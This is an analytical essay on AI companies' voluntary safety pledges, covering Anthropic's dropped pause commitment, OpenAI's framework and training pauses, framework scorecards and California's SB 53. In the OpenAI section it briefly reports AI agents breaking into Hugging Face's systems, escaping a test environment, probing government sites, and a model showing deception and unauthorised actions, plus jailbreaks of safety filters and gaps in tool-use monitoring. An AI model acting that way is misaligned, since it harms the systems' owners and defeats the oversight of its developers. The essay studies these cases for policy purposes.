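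The retired goal concerned Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes how it wants the model to behave. Anthropic had promised to check a sample of its training data against the constitution. It did so, found nothing that its existing reviews had missed, and stopped running the check routinely, which seems reasonable. It had also promised to thoroughly test its arguments about Claude's alignment, for example by trying its methods on models it had deliberately trained to misbehave. It did less of this than it had intended and gave no reason in its log. For now, Anthropic promises at least to keep the public constitution up to date, which is a much smaller commitment.

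Some of the promises are almost impossible to break. After the data retention report, Anthropic had six weeks to publish a new goal or announce that it would not set one, and it announced that it would not. By 15 January 2027, it is due to publish a proposal on the pace of AI development or explain why it decided against one. Such promises make a company account for its decisions, but keeping them shows very little about how safe the company is.

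### What would the company have done anyway?

A company can keep a promise that didn't change what it did. In their automated search, Wang and colleagues asked what each company had done since the beginning of 2023, about six months before anyone signed the White House commitments. A company could therefore earn points for work it did before signing. For example, OpenAI had outside experts try to break GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023, and such outside testing is one of the 30 indicators.

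The six highest-scoring companies were also the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group, and earlier signatories tended to score higher than later ones. Signing early may have made these companies try harder, but companies that already did a lot of safety work had less to lose by signing early and would have scored well anyway.

Anthropic's Roadmap allows a closer look, because the company stated in advance how confident it was of meeting its goals. It was "highly confident" about both goals due on 1 April, and it met them. But confidence did not always predict success. Anthropic only partly met the constitution goal, though it had described its existing practice as "fairly similar" to that goal, and it met the jailbreak goal early despite being less confident about it. A goal close to a company's current practice can still slip if other work seems more important.

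Anthropic has also said that it declined to set another public goal on data retention because it was already running a major project on the subject and thought that other internal processes would keep the work moving. If that was right, another public goal would have added to Anthropic's record of kept promises without making the public safer.

To measure the effect of modest commitments, researchers would need to know what companies were doing when they signed and what similar companies did without signing. Wang and colleagues scored only signatories. They recommend that companies report after six months on what they have done about each commitment, partly to show whether their conduct changed. Even a comparison with non-signatories would be imperfect because, as with treaties, the companies most willing to sign may be those that already planned to comply.

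## Does a demanding pledge change the company that makes it?

Defenders of ambitious promises say that trying to keep one pushes a company to do safety work it would otherwise have put off. The company still has that work if it later drops the promise, so on this view even a broken pledge can leave people safer.

Karnofsky (2026), who led the removal of Anthropic's pause commitment, gives the most detailed account from inside a company of how a demanding pledge affects it. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he credits the old policy with one partial success and one mixed result, and says that its most ambitious parts were starting to do harm.

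### The forcing-function argument

A forcing function is a public goal or deadline that makes an organisation do work it would otherwise postpone. In a safety framework, the company announces that a model with a certain ability is unsafe without a certain safeguard. Its researchers keep making models more capable, so the ability will probably arrive whether or not the safeguard is ready. If the ability arrives first, the company must either stop or admit that it is going ahead without something it called necessary. Managers want to avoid both, so they find money and staff for the safeguard beforehand.

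Karnofsky, who worked with METR on the original idea in 2023, says the idea required only that falling short of a public standard would be embarrassing, not that the commitment be unbreakable.

If embarrassment is enough, Anthropic could drop the threat of a pause and keep most of the benefit. Karnofsky thinks this is roughly right. In his view, the old policy worked mainly because everyone at the company knew that a goal was public and had the leaders' support, so anyone who endangered it would meet resistance. He concedes that annoyed bosses and poor performance reviews are a weaker incentive than the possibility of having to stop training. He hopes that more specific and realistic goals will compensate, but says that Anthropic's staff have debated this a lot and that he can't be confident.

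### Jailbreaks and security

Karnofsky's best example is resistance to jailbreaks that would get a model to help with chemical or biological weapons. He says Anthropic's researchers worked on filters to block these jailbreaks largely because the policy put pressure on them to do so. Besides the research, engineers had to build the filters into the systems that serve customers and keep their running costs low. Other staff had to handle complaints about blocked harmless requests, decide which customers could have exemptions, and make sure partner companies selling access to Claude ran the same filters.

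Many of these people had other priorities and different views of what was dangerous. Karnofsky expects that, without a shared goal, some would have worked on the problem and others wouldn't have, leaving the defences weak. The policy gave one official, the Responsible Scaling Officer, a reason to be involved in all these decisions. Anthropic also wrote a public report explaining why its safeguards met the standard, and staff who wanted to loosen one later had to consider how to explain the change in the next update.

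Outsiders disagree about how strong the result is. In a comment on Karnofsky's post, Habryka estimated that roughly ten hours of effort would jailbreak any model, which would barely slow down a serious attacker. Another commenter replied that Habryka's example concerned a chemical weapon, which the safeguards did not cover at the time. A member of the team behind that jailbreak said they had later got past the biological filters too, with about 40 person-hours of skilled work, and that their report had led to a fix. These jailbreaks are compatible with Karnofsky's claim, which is only that Anthropic would have done worse without something like the policy.

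He is less sure that the work was worth the attention it got. The policy required Anthropic to build very strong protections for a few dangerous topics, and he wonders whether moderate protection across many topics would have been better. The eleven-month gap in these filters, which Anthropic disclosed in August 2026, also shows that a strong push to build a safeguard doesn't guarantee that it keeps working.

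The effect on security was more mixed. Anthropic hired more security staff and worked hard to limit how much data could leave its network. Model weights are huge files, so such limits make them slow to steal. Karnofsky considers this a reasonable bet, but worries that the focus on weights drew attention away from many small, dull improvements that would have protected the company against a wider range of attacks.

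Staff also disagreed about what the ASL-3 security standard required. Some thought it meant that even a technically sophisticated employee with authorised access couldn't steal the weights, which Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time available. Others thought it didn't cover theft by such employees, and he suspects Anthropic would have met that narrower standard even without the data limits.

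### Goals nobody could reach

The next tiers were much harder to meet. Staff generally understood them to require protection against government-backed hacking programmes. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that its models would reach the relevant thresholds within about two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build that security in time without pausing development, possibly for years, or restricting the models so heavily that the effect would be similar.

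According to the forcing-function argument, a requirement this serious and this close should have produced a frantic effort. Karnofsky says the urgency that had driven the ASL-3 work disappeared instead. Staff could try long shots that would probably waste resources, or make ordinary improvements and hope that the requirement would not apply soon.

Habryka agrees that the target was unreachable but opposes much of Anthropic's response. He says he told Anthropic employees for years that no company could keep out state-backed hackers without drastic measures, and that nearly all of them dismissed this. If he remembers correctly, much of the staff did not regard the goal as hopeless. They may have been too confident to feel any urgency, which would be a different failure from the one Karnofsky describes.

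The unreachable tiers also affected how Anthropic judged its own models. If it declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, its policy would require a slowdown that could badly damage the company and that Karnofsky thought would bring the public little benefit. He describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the dangerous abilities and that safeguards were on track, though he doesn't think this pressure led Anthropic to make any unreasonable calls.

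This is a serious objection to demanding pledges, because a pause commitment only works if somebody is willing to say that the threshold has been crossed. The pressure not to say so is greatest when the evidence is ambiguous, as Anthropic's usually was. The company judged that its models were below the threshold for AI research while the pause commitment was in force, and said they had met it only after dropping the commitment. That fits Karnofsky's account, but by then the models had also had nine months to improve, and Anthropic had rewritten the threshold twice.

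Karnofsky's remedy was to make bad news less damaging to the company. Anthropic could also have kept the penalty and let outsiders decide whether a model had crossed the line. He favours outside review but considers it risky and experimental. An unfair reviewer would gain credibility from seeing secret evidence, and Anthropic couldn't easily argue back without revealing it.

### "Ambitious but achievable"

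Karnofsky concludes that a forcing function works best with an ambitious but achievable target. He compares it to running five kilometres, where he would get a faster time by aiming for a personal record than for a world record. The goal should also be one that will still be worth reaching even if circumstances change. Otherwise a company may spend years on a safeguard that turns out to matter less than something it neglected. When staff think a requirement is unreasonable, they may satisfy its wording and ignore its purpose.

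Anthropic adopted the same formula for its public Roadmap goals. Karnofsky says that before setting a goal, the company asked who would have to be involved and whether those people thought it was doable. It also tried to imagine situations in which it would regret the commitment.

The formula is sensible but hard to apply in advance. Karnofsky says only that the jailbreak goal "turned out" to be achievable. He had backed some goals that looked unreachable, partly because AI progresses quickly and he might have been wrong about them. A company that uses the formula also decides for itself what it can achieve, and has an obvious interest in choosing easy goals. Anthropic has not chosen only easy ones, since it gave at least one of its Roadmap goals only moderate odds.

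Anthropic based its old goals on what would make the risk low, and an achievable goal may fall far short of that. If safety requires security that can resist governments, a company that reaches a lower standard on time has made progress but is still not safe. Karnofsky accepts this. He doesn't believe any voluntary policy could keep risks low, and he wants a company to reduce risk as much as it can for a given amount of commercial harm.

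All of this comes from one insider. Karnofsky had been pushing for the new policy for about a year, so he had a reason to dwell on the old one's faults. His praise for the old policy's effect on jailbreaks is a bit more believable because it runs against that interest, though he had also helped invent such policies and advised on the jailbreak effort. Anthropic's official assessment agrees that the old policy led to stronger safeguards, but it also announced a rewrite that Karnofsky led, so it adds little independent evidence.

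### Did OpenAI's framework make it stop?

OpenAI's conduct in the summer and autumn of 2026 offers some evidence from another company. It interrupted its work several times, for different reasons.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI held back | Main reason | Role of its framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| July or August | Two weeks of reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | A security breach | Doubtful |
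| From 7 August | Work on Astra without tighter security controls | Astra might be at the Critical level | Direct |
| Until 28 August | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | New safety requirements not yet in place | Partial |
| Late September | Training of its latest models | Agents misbehaved on government websites | None reported |
| 28 September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Deception and unauthorised behaviour | None reported |

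In the breach, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while taking a cybersecurity test. OpenAI had at first attributed the two-week pause to Astra as well, but its September post described it as a response to the breach. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) also links the slowdown to a model's escape from its test environment. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) dates this first halt to July. If that is right, the halt began before OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra in August, so the framework's Critical threshold can't have triggered it.

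The threshold had a clearer effect on Astra itself. When OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical abilities, it presented the new restrictions as a consequence of that finding. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required the slowdown. OpenAI was already monitoring tool use in training and evaluation runs for its stronger models, and it extended this to all of Astra's tool use. It estimates that monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing cost of running the monitored models. So a threshold the company had written in advance led it to accept a real expense. It released Astra 27 days after the announcement, so in its own judgement it could satisfy this demanding rule fairly quickly.

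The framework did less to prevent the Hugging Face breach. Astra was the first model OpenAI rated Critical, so the rule requiring safeguards during development had never applied. OpenAI had also left some tool-using runs out of its monitoring. It now says it needs an approach that goes beyond the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting the document as its models approached the highest thresholds. A rewrite could close the gap, but it lets the company change its strictest rules just as they begin to apply.

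The shelved release is weaker evidence for the framework. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) adds that the model showed what the company considered high levels of deception and went beyond its instructions without checking back.

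Neither account links the decision to a threshold in the framework. A connection is possible, because OpenAI had said in September that safeguards for a model with Astra's cyber abilities must also stop the model itself from taking harmful actions. A deceptive successor with similar abilities might fail that requirement. But OpenAI may have applied a separate standard for releases, or responded to public pressure. It confirmed the decision the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump.

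Anthropic provides a rough comparison, since it had dropped its pause commitment in February. In mid-August it still insisted that its safety measures were good enough to continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that by 2 September the company had paused some training after hacks by rogue agents. Both companies stopped some training after incidents, though only OpenAI still had a rule about halting development. With only two companies to compare, both under heavy public scrutiny, nobody can separate the effect of the rule from other influences. Still, the alarming incidents seem to explain the pauses better than the written commitments do.

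The promise may have had a less direct effect. When OpenAI announced its pause, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had "always said" it would act if capabilities outran safety, Axios reported. An executive can cite a public promise to justify slowing down, and has to explain it away if the company doesn't.

### What experiments on goals have found

Psychologists have studied difficult goals for decades, mostly with individuals. Edwin Locke and Gary Latham summarised this research in *Building a Practically Useful Theory of Goal Setting and Task Motivation* (2002). People with specific, difficult goals did better than people who were only asked to do their best. In meta-analyses, which pool many studies, the advantage ranged from 0.42 to 0.80 standard deviations. The average person with a hard goal did better than about 66 percent of the do-your-best group at the low end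 of that range, and about 79 percent at the high end.

In an early field study in 1975, Latham and James Baldes looked at log-truck drivers who had been loading their trucks to only about 60 percent of the legal weight. After managers set a goal of 94 percent, loads rose to around 90 percent within a few months. The drivers missed the target but did far better than before, as defenders of ambitious pledges would hope.

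The drivers already knew how to load a truck, though. Locke and Latham found that performance rises with difficulty only until people reach the limit of their ability or stop being committed to the goal. In a 1987 meta-analysis, Robert Wood, Anthony Mento and Locke also found that difficult goals had a smaller effect on complex tasks, including scientific and engineering work (0.42), than on simple ones such as brainstorming (0.76). When people don't yet know how to do something, aiming to find methods can work better than aiming for a result. Anthropic's promise to start a few ambitious security research projects is closer to this kind of goal than its old promise to have finished security measures in place.

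Karnofsky's higher tiers were what management researchers call stretch goals. In their 2011 paper *The Paradox of Stretch Goals*, Sim Sitkin and four co-authors defined these as goals that seem impossible with an organisation's current practices, skills and knowledge. They argued that such goals are most likely to help organisations that have recently done well and have resources to spare, but that struggling organisations are more tempted to try them. The paper is theoretical, so it doesn't measure how often this happens. AI companies have had plenty of recent success, but they ration computing power and skilled staff as they race their rivals, so they may not have much to spare for a safety goal that seems impossible.

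In 2017, Shayne Gary and three colleagues tested stretch goals in two experiments where participants ran a simulated business. Some received moderate goals and others very hard ones. The hard goals helped a few participants do very well, but many abandoned them for lower ones they set themselves. Average performance did not improve, and the median fell. This resembles what Karnofsky saw with Anthropic's higher tiers.

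*Goal Setting as a Motivator of Unethical Behavior*, published by Maurice Schweitzer, Lisa Ordóñez and Bambi Douma in 2004, reports the experiment closest to the problem of risk assessment. Students played seven one-minute rounds of a game, making words from a set of letters. One group was asked only to do its best. A second had a goal of nine words per round, and a third had the same goal and was offered $2 for each round in which they reached it. The students checked their own work and reported their scores, which the researchers later compared with the students' workbooks.

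Students who missed a goal were more likely to overstate their scores than those who were simply doing their best, even when no money was at stake. They were especially likely to do so when they fell just short.

Like an AI company, the students graded their own work. A company faces a similar temptation when a safeguard is nearly good enough, or when a model has nearly reached a threshold. This may explain why a security requirement that was years out of reach could still distort Anthropic's judgement. The company could avoid needing that security by judging an ambiguous test result slightly more favourably.

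A false report in the game took one student a few seconds and hurt nobody, whereas a false safety assessment would have to get past many employees, some of whom joined the company because they worry about these risks, and could lead to lawsuits or a leak. But a company has far more than $2 at stake, and nobody needs to lie outright when the tests are vague enough for honest people to disagree. The experiment therefore can't show how often companies misjudge their models, but it suggests that outsiders most need to check borderline results.

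## Do demanding pledges raise industry standards or take the place of regulation?

Competitors can copy a demanding pledge and lawmakers can turn it into a rule for everyone, so it may do lasting good even if the company that made it later backs out. But lawmakers and campaigners can also take the pledge as a sign that they can leave the problem to the company. People who work on AI safety disagree about which effect Anthropic's 2023 policy mostly had.

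### How frameworks spread

When governments and companies met in Seoul in May 2024, only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published safety frameworks. Magic, an American start-up, and Naver, a South Korean internet company, published theirs that summer. Most of the other frameworks came out around February 2025, the deadline set in Seoul. Wildeford noted in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* that these did not come only from American companies, since G42, from the United Arab Emirates, also published one.

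Williams and Freund write that many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, so its example mattered. But governments also pressed companies to act. Britain asked leading AI companies to publish their safety policies before its summit in November 2023, and the Seoul deadline was a major reason for the rush to publish in February 2025. METR had also been promoting the idea. Some kind of framework would probably have spread without Anthropic, perhaps later and in a weaker form.

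Several companies still had no published safety framework at the end of 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) lists the French company Mistral and the Chinese companies Zhipu, 01.AI and Minimax among those that signed the Seoul commitments but published no framework. DeepSeek and Alibaba never signed the commitments.

### What lawmakers took from the frameworks

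In July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice that companies can sign to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. California's governor signed SB 53 that September, and New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December. In each case, a large developer has to write down how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks, and then do what it wrote. Williams and Freund describe the voluntary frameworks as a foundation for all three.

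A company can comply with California's SB 53 without making any promise to pause. New York's legislature voted to ban the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor then negotiated changes that brought the law much closer to California's, which has no such ban. The EU code comes closest to a duty to pause, because its signatories agree to go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. But each company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, and Meta refused to sign.

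Lawmakers required companies to have a framework but set no fixed point at which a company must stop. This may be because, in Karnofsky's experience of policy discussions, officials care enormously about whether a safety measure is feasible without slowing the industry, and find it much easier to require something companies already do. Wildeford says this happened in aviation, where airlines voluntarily adopted safety practices before American regulators made them compulsory.

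If that is how pledges become law, a modest promise that companies keep is more useful to lawmakers than an ambitious one that nobody has carried out. By 2025 companies had shown that they could write frameworks, test models and publish results, but none had shown that it could stop training for a long time and stay in business.

### What the frameworks promise

Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI scored all twelve published frameworks in December 2025. They drew 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, weighted them, and rated how fully each framework met each criterion, from 0 to 100 percent. A firm promise scored higher than a phrase such as "we may consider".

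Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent, followed by OpenAI with 33. The median was 18, and Cohere came last with 8. These scores look worse than they are, because the researchers deliberately chose a standard that older industries took decades to reach. They also combined the best score any company earned on each criterion into a hypothetical framework, which scored 54 percent. If companies had been copying each other's strongest promises, the typical framework would have moved towards that figure, but the median was only a third of it.

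The highest score on halting development was 50 percent, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI each received. The other eight companies scored 25 percent or less. Meta clearly promised to stop, but only for a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so the promise might not apply if a rival's model could do the same damage. xAI wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down" a system. METR counted eight frameworks with conditions for halting development, so the pause commitment did spread on paper, but most companies left themselves free to decide at the time whether to stop.

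A high score doesn't prove that a company is careful. Stelling and colleagues checked whether a framework described a process, but couldn't tell whether the process was good or whether staff followed it. SaferAI had also helped write G42's framework, which came third.

Companies outside the five leading developers had the best score on 16 of the 65 criteria. This might mean that the leaders could learn from smaller companies. It might also mean a company without a dangerous model can promise more, because it doesn't expect to act on the promise soon. Anthropic was in a similar position in 2023, when the models that would have required its hardest safeguards were still years away.

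### The Summer 2026 AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) assesses companies' conduct as well as their documents. Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and governance. They used public material up to 3 June 2026 and survey responses from five of the companies. Each reviewer graded only the areas they knew well and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute then averaged the grades.

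On a scale where an A is worth 4, Anthropic scored 2.66, OpenAI 2.28, Google DeepMind 2.01 and Meta 1.32. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Anthropic's safety framework had been the most ambitious. The company dropped its pause commitment more than three months before the institute stopped collecting evidence, but the reviewers still gave what remained of the framework the highest grade, a B-minus.

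The reviewers still criticized the withdrawal harshly. They found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or voided pledges to pause, and one wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The institute recommended that Anthropic and Google DeepMind reverse course.

The institute and its reviewers are not neutral. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* noted that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic AI risk, and that several panel members, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, share its concerns. One indicator gives companies credit for endorsing a 2025 statement against building superintelligence, which the institute organised, and another gives them credit for answering the institute's survey. Mistral told Axios that the method penalises companies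 that release their model weights for others to adapt.

These leanings may well have lowered some grades. They matter less for the finding about pause pledges, because anyone can compare the old and new texts. In comments that the Future of Life Institute published with the index, Russell said that companies now planned to release new systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so", which goes beyond the texts. Within three months, OpenAI had restricted work on Astra under its framework and shelved another model that fell short of its standards.

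### Who weakened their commitments first?

If Anthropic's withdrawal caused the others to retreat, it should have come first. The dates mostly point the other way.

| Date | Company | Change |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic | May lower its safeguards if a competitor is about to pass a threshold without equivalent ones |
| February 2025 | Google DeepMind | Adoption of its safeguards may depend on whether other companies adopt similar ones |
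| April 2025 | OpenAI | May adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards |
| August 2025 | xAI | Leaves out capability thresholds and outside testing of safeguards, both of which its draft had included |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind | May justify a release by arguing that it adds little risk to what competitors' models already create |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Drops the pause commitment |

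OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had all loosened their frameworks before Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause. Meta weakened its pledge at some point between February 2025, when it published its framework, and June 2026, so it is unclear whether it did so before or after Anthropic.

Anthropic's wider escape clause came before all of these changes and may have made such clauses seem acceptable. OpenAI's version followed six months later with more conditions. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. But METR had suggested similar clauses as early as 2023, so the companies may have taken the same advice.

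These clauses make each company's standard depend on what the others do. Suppose three companies each allow themselves to drop a safeguard once any rival goes without it. If one is careless, all three may drop it, and each can say that it followed its own policy. The Frontier Model Forum has defended relative standards, arguing that fixed ones put careful companies at a disadvantage. That is true, and it is why fixed standards work better when they bind every company.

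xAI's change is the most suspicious. According to Stelling and colleagues, its Grok 4 model, released in July 2025, exceeded the thresholds for cyberattack ability in the company's draft framework. The final framework, published the next month, had no such thresholds. xAI had also replaced "would" with "may" throughout. Google DeepMind's revision was vaguer in places too. For example, its earlier version described AI research moving at perhaps twice its 2020–2024 rate, and the new one said only "substantially accelerating". Neither company explained these changes, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether it had learned something or was making its own life easier. Anthropic's much bigger change came with a long public explanation.

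Williams and Freund feared that other companies would use Anthropic's new policy as an excuse to weaken their own without becoming more open in return. The best evidence so far suggests otherwise. OpenAI still applied its Critical threshold to Astra six months after Anthropic's withdrawal, though OpenAI's rewritten framework may be looser.

### Did pledges draw effort away from regulation?

Oliver Habryka thinks the whole approach was a serious mistake. By his account, people worried about AI had to choose in 2023 what to ask of governments. They could say that progress was already too fast and ask for rules that would take effect immediately, such as limits on the computing power used for training. Or they could ask for if-then commitments, which even sceptics might accept because nothing would happen until a model crossed a threshold.

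Habryka estimates that about 60 percent of the field's talent and funding went into if-then commitments and the tests they required. He says the tests never became clear enough to trigger anything, and that the few companies that made such commitments came to regret them. He also thinks too few people were explaining the danger to policymakers directly. He would have preferred the field to campaign for legal liability, heavy auditing, taxes on AI chips or a halt to new data centres.

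Karnofsky disagrees with much of this history. He says testing models for dangerous abilities was popular before anyone proposed if-then commitments, and that most people in AI safety worked on neither. He also thinks the past three years count more heavily against campaigns for an immediate pause. SB 53 and the EU code both contain a good deal of the framework approach, while he sees roughly no progress on laws that explicitly aim to slow AI down.

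Habryka answers that he wanted rules that would slow companies gradually, not a sudden pause in 2023. He points to SB 1047, a California bill that would have made developers liable for some of the harm their models caused. The legislature passed it in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the next month.

SB 1047 complicates both men's arguments. It was tougher than SB 53, and the legislature passed it while voluntary pledges were in force. But it required developers to write and follow safety protocols, much as the voluntary frameworks did. Newsom's main stated objection was that it singled out the largest and most expensive models. He did not say that the companies' promises made the bill unnecessary.

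Beth Barnes, who founded METR, disputed the claim about talent, saying that only two or three of METR's current employees had held full-time jobs in technical AI safety before joining. Another commenter listed fourteen who had been involved in the field for years, but Barnes replied that many had been students, grantmakers or part-time researchers. She also said that METR's main purpose was to keep finding out how dangerous AI systems were, so that the knowledge would be available if politicians became more willing to act. That work remains useful without a pause commitment, as METR's reviews of Anthropic's Risk Reports show.

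During the argument, Habryka lowered his estimate of how much safety work at Anthropic revolved around its scaling policy from "most" to 15 to 20 percent. His broader estimate of 60 percent has no data behind it either. He is probably right that the frameworks took up a lot of skilled people's time, but nobody can say how much legislation those people would have won by working on something else.

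Pledges might also have made policymakers complacent. In a reply to Evan Hubinger's 2023 defence of scaling policies, Wasil worried that policymakers would come away with "a misleadingly positive impression". He wanted companies to name the specific tests they would run and what they would do if a model failed them. Anthropic's statement to the British government later that year gave officials some reason to form that impression.

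A letter from OpenAI offers more direct evidence of substitution. In August 2025, while California was considering SB 53, OpenAI urged Governor Newsom to treat developers as complying with state rules if they had signed the EU code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI argued that this would avoid duplication, a reasonable aim. But signing either is voluntary, so OpenAI was asking California to accept a promise made elsewhere in place of its own law. Newsom signed SB 53 the following month.

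### When self-regulation keeps a law away

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000), by John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett, presents an economic model of an industry that cuts its pollution voluntarily to prevent stricter rules. The companies first choose how much to cut. Members of the public then decide whether to campaign for a law, which takes time and money. If they do, both sides lobby and the government sets the standard. The companies therefore try to cut just enough that a campaign isn't worth the trouble.

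Suppose a law would bring safeguards worth 10 to the public, and winning it would cost campaigners 3, leaving the public 7 better off. If companies voluntarily provide safeguards worth 4, the law would add 6, so the campaign is still worthwhile. If they provide 8, the law would add only 2, which is less than the cost of the campaign, so the campaigners don't pursue it. The companies benefit because they provide 8 instead of the 10 the law would have required. The public also benefits because it gets 8 without a campaign, instead of a net 7 with one.

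Maxwell and his colleagues found some support for this in American data on toxic chemicals. Companies reduced their releases more in states where more people belonged to conservation groups and a campaign was therefore more likely.

But the companies in the model actually cut their pollution before anyone decides whether to campaign. An AI company that promises to pause has done nothing yet. If campaigners believe the promise and the company breaks it, the result changes:

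| What companies promise | What they deliver | Does anyone campaign for a law? | What the public ends up with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | Yes | 7 |
| 8 | 8 | No | 8 |
| 8 | 4 | No | 4 |

The ambitious pledge is best for the public if the companies keep it and worst if they break it. The modest pledge is better than the broken ambitious one, even though the companies deliver the same safeguards in both cases, because people still have a reason to seek a law.

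If a law was never likely, the broken ambitious pledge leaves the public no worse off than the modest one. Suppose a campaign has only a one-in-five chance of success. Even if the companies promise nothing, its expected benefit is 2 (a fifth of 10), less than its cost of 3, so nobody campaigns in any of the three cases.

Much of the dispute between Habryka and Karnofsky is about this probability. Karnofsky's view fits Washington, where a federal law on catastrophic risk looked unlikely for most of the period, partly because of competition with China. Habryka's view fits California better, because its legislature had already passed a tougher bill. Even so, the pledges did not stop California lawmakers from trying again the next year.

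### Telling safety-washing from sincere failure

A company that never meant to keep its pledge and one that tried and failed can end up with the same missing safeguard, but the difference is easier to see in what they did earlier. Anthropic hired security staff and built filters against jailbreaks while its pause commitment was in force, which is hard to explain if the policy was only for show. The Future of Life Institute found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team, or any procedure linking its thresholds to decisions about releasing models.

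How a company changes its promise also helps show whether it made the promise in good faith. An unexplained change made just after a model exceeds the old limit looks worse than one the company announces in advance and defends in public. But a good explanation doesn't prove good faith, since a company that had been safety-washing all along could write one too.

Lobbying is more revealing because it requires a company to give something up. If a company says that it can't keep a pledge because its rivals won't do the same, it should want a law that binds them all. Williams and Freund made this point about Anthropic in early 2026 and thought that the company was doing less than its own argument called for. Anthropic did endorse SB 53 before the governor signed it, and in February 2026 it gave $20 million to Public First Action, a political group that supports AI regulation. The Future of Life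 Institute's reviewers found that reassuring statements by leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI didn't match their companies' commercial conduct or positions on legislation.

People in a large company also rarely all have the same motives. Safety staff may write a pledge in earnest while the executives who approve it see it mainly as good publicity, so outsiders can find real evidence of both motives.

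A modest pledge can be safety-washing too. xAI's loose limit on dishonesty would be easy to keep and would still let the company say it holds its models to a standard of honesty. In a smaller example, the index graded companies without any framework slightly higher for having signed safety commitments, though one reviewer dismissed those commitments as "generic and used only as a reference". Another reviewer complained of companies "pushing their product as safer than alternatives" when they barely differ on the largest risks.

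Safety-washing may be harder to expose when a company makes modest promises than when it makes ambitious ones. When Anthropic withdrew its pause commitment, critics could quote the old text and ask what had happened. A company that promises almost nothing can keep its word for years and cite its perfect record to argue against any proposed law.

### When company leaders ask for rules

In mid-2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced within days of each other that they supported having the option to slow or pause the development of the most advanced AI, and Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said he would also support a pause. The Future of Life Institute noted that this support came with many conditions. Well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, would have to stop at the same time and under identical terms that others could verify. No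 company offered to go first, and none defined what would trigger a pause, what would end it, or who would decide.

A company risks very little by supporting a pause on those terms, because they are so unlikely to be met. David Krueger, one of the index's reviewers, welcomed the calls for a pause but said that chief executives were still not telling people how urgent the risk was. The calls are weak evidence that pledges lead to regulation, and a company could use them as a reason to keep developing AI until everyone agrees to pause.

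Dario Amodei's November essay was more specific. Alongside Anthropic's pause on general releases, he proposed American legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing and let the government block dangerous training. He also suggested that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. A law like this wouldn't depend on China, and it would also restrict Anthropic.

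That is closer to the path to regulation that Karnofsky and Hubinger say they hoped for in 2023 than to companies making pledges to keep the law away. Still, Amodei may have commercial reasons as well as sincere ones. Anthropic already pays for many of these safeguards, so a law that made its rivals pay for them too would help it compete. And if its ideas shape the law, the rules will probably suit it better than rules written by its critics.

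His proposal also came three years after Anthropic's first policy and nine months after the company dropped its commitment to pause. Habryka could reasonably say that the companies asked for binding rules only once their voluntary ones had failed. But that failure may have strengthened the case for a law. Karnofsky accepts that regulators learned from the withdrawal that companies won't pause on their own, and he thinks they were better off knowing it. If Anthropic had promised only modest safeguards in 2023 and kept them all, regulators would have had less evidence of this.

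## What can outsiders do when a company breaks its pledge?

Outsiders can compare a company's published promise with its conduct, but that does little unless somebody can find out what the company did and make it face consequences for falling short. Until 2026, this job fell mostly to employees, journalists and campaigners. California's SB 53, which took effect that January, made it illegal for a large developer to break its own safety framework and gave the state's attorney general a role in enforcement.

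### What SB 53 requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) places its main duties on companies that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. Each company must publish, implement and comply with a framework describing how it approaches ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside testing, the security of unreleased model weights and risks from its own internal use of its models.

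The company chooses nearly all the content. For example, it has to explain how it sets thresholds, but it can set them wherever it likes.

The law also lets a company change its framework. The company must review the framework at least once a year, and if it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It doesn't need anyone's permission, and the law sets no standard for a good justification. So a company can still withdraw an important promise from its framework, but it can no longer do so quietly. Anthropic published its reasons on the day it dropped the pause commitment, which would have satisfied this rule.

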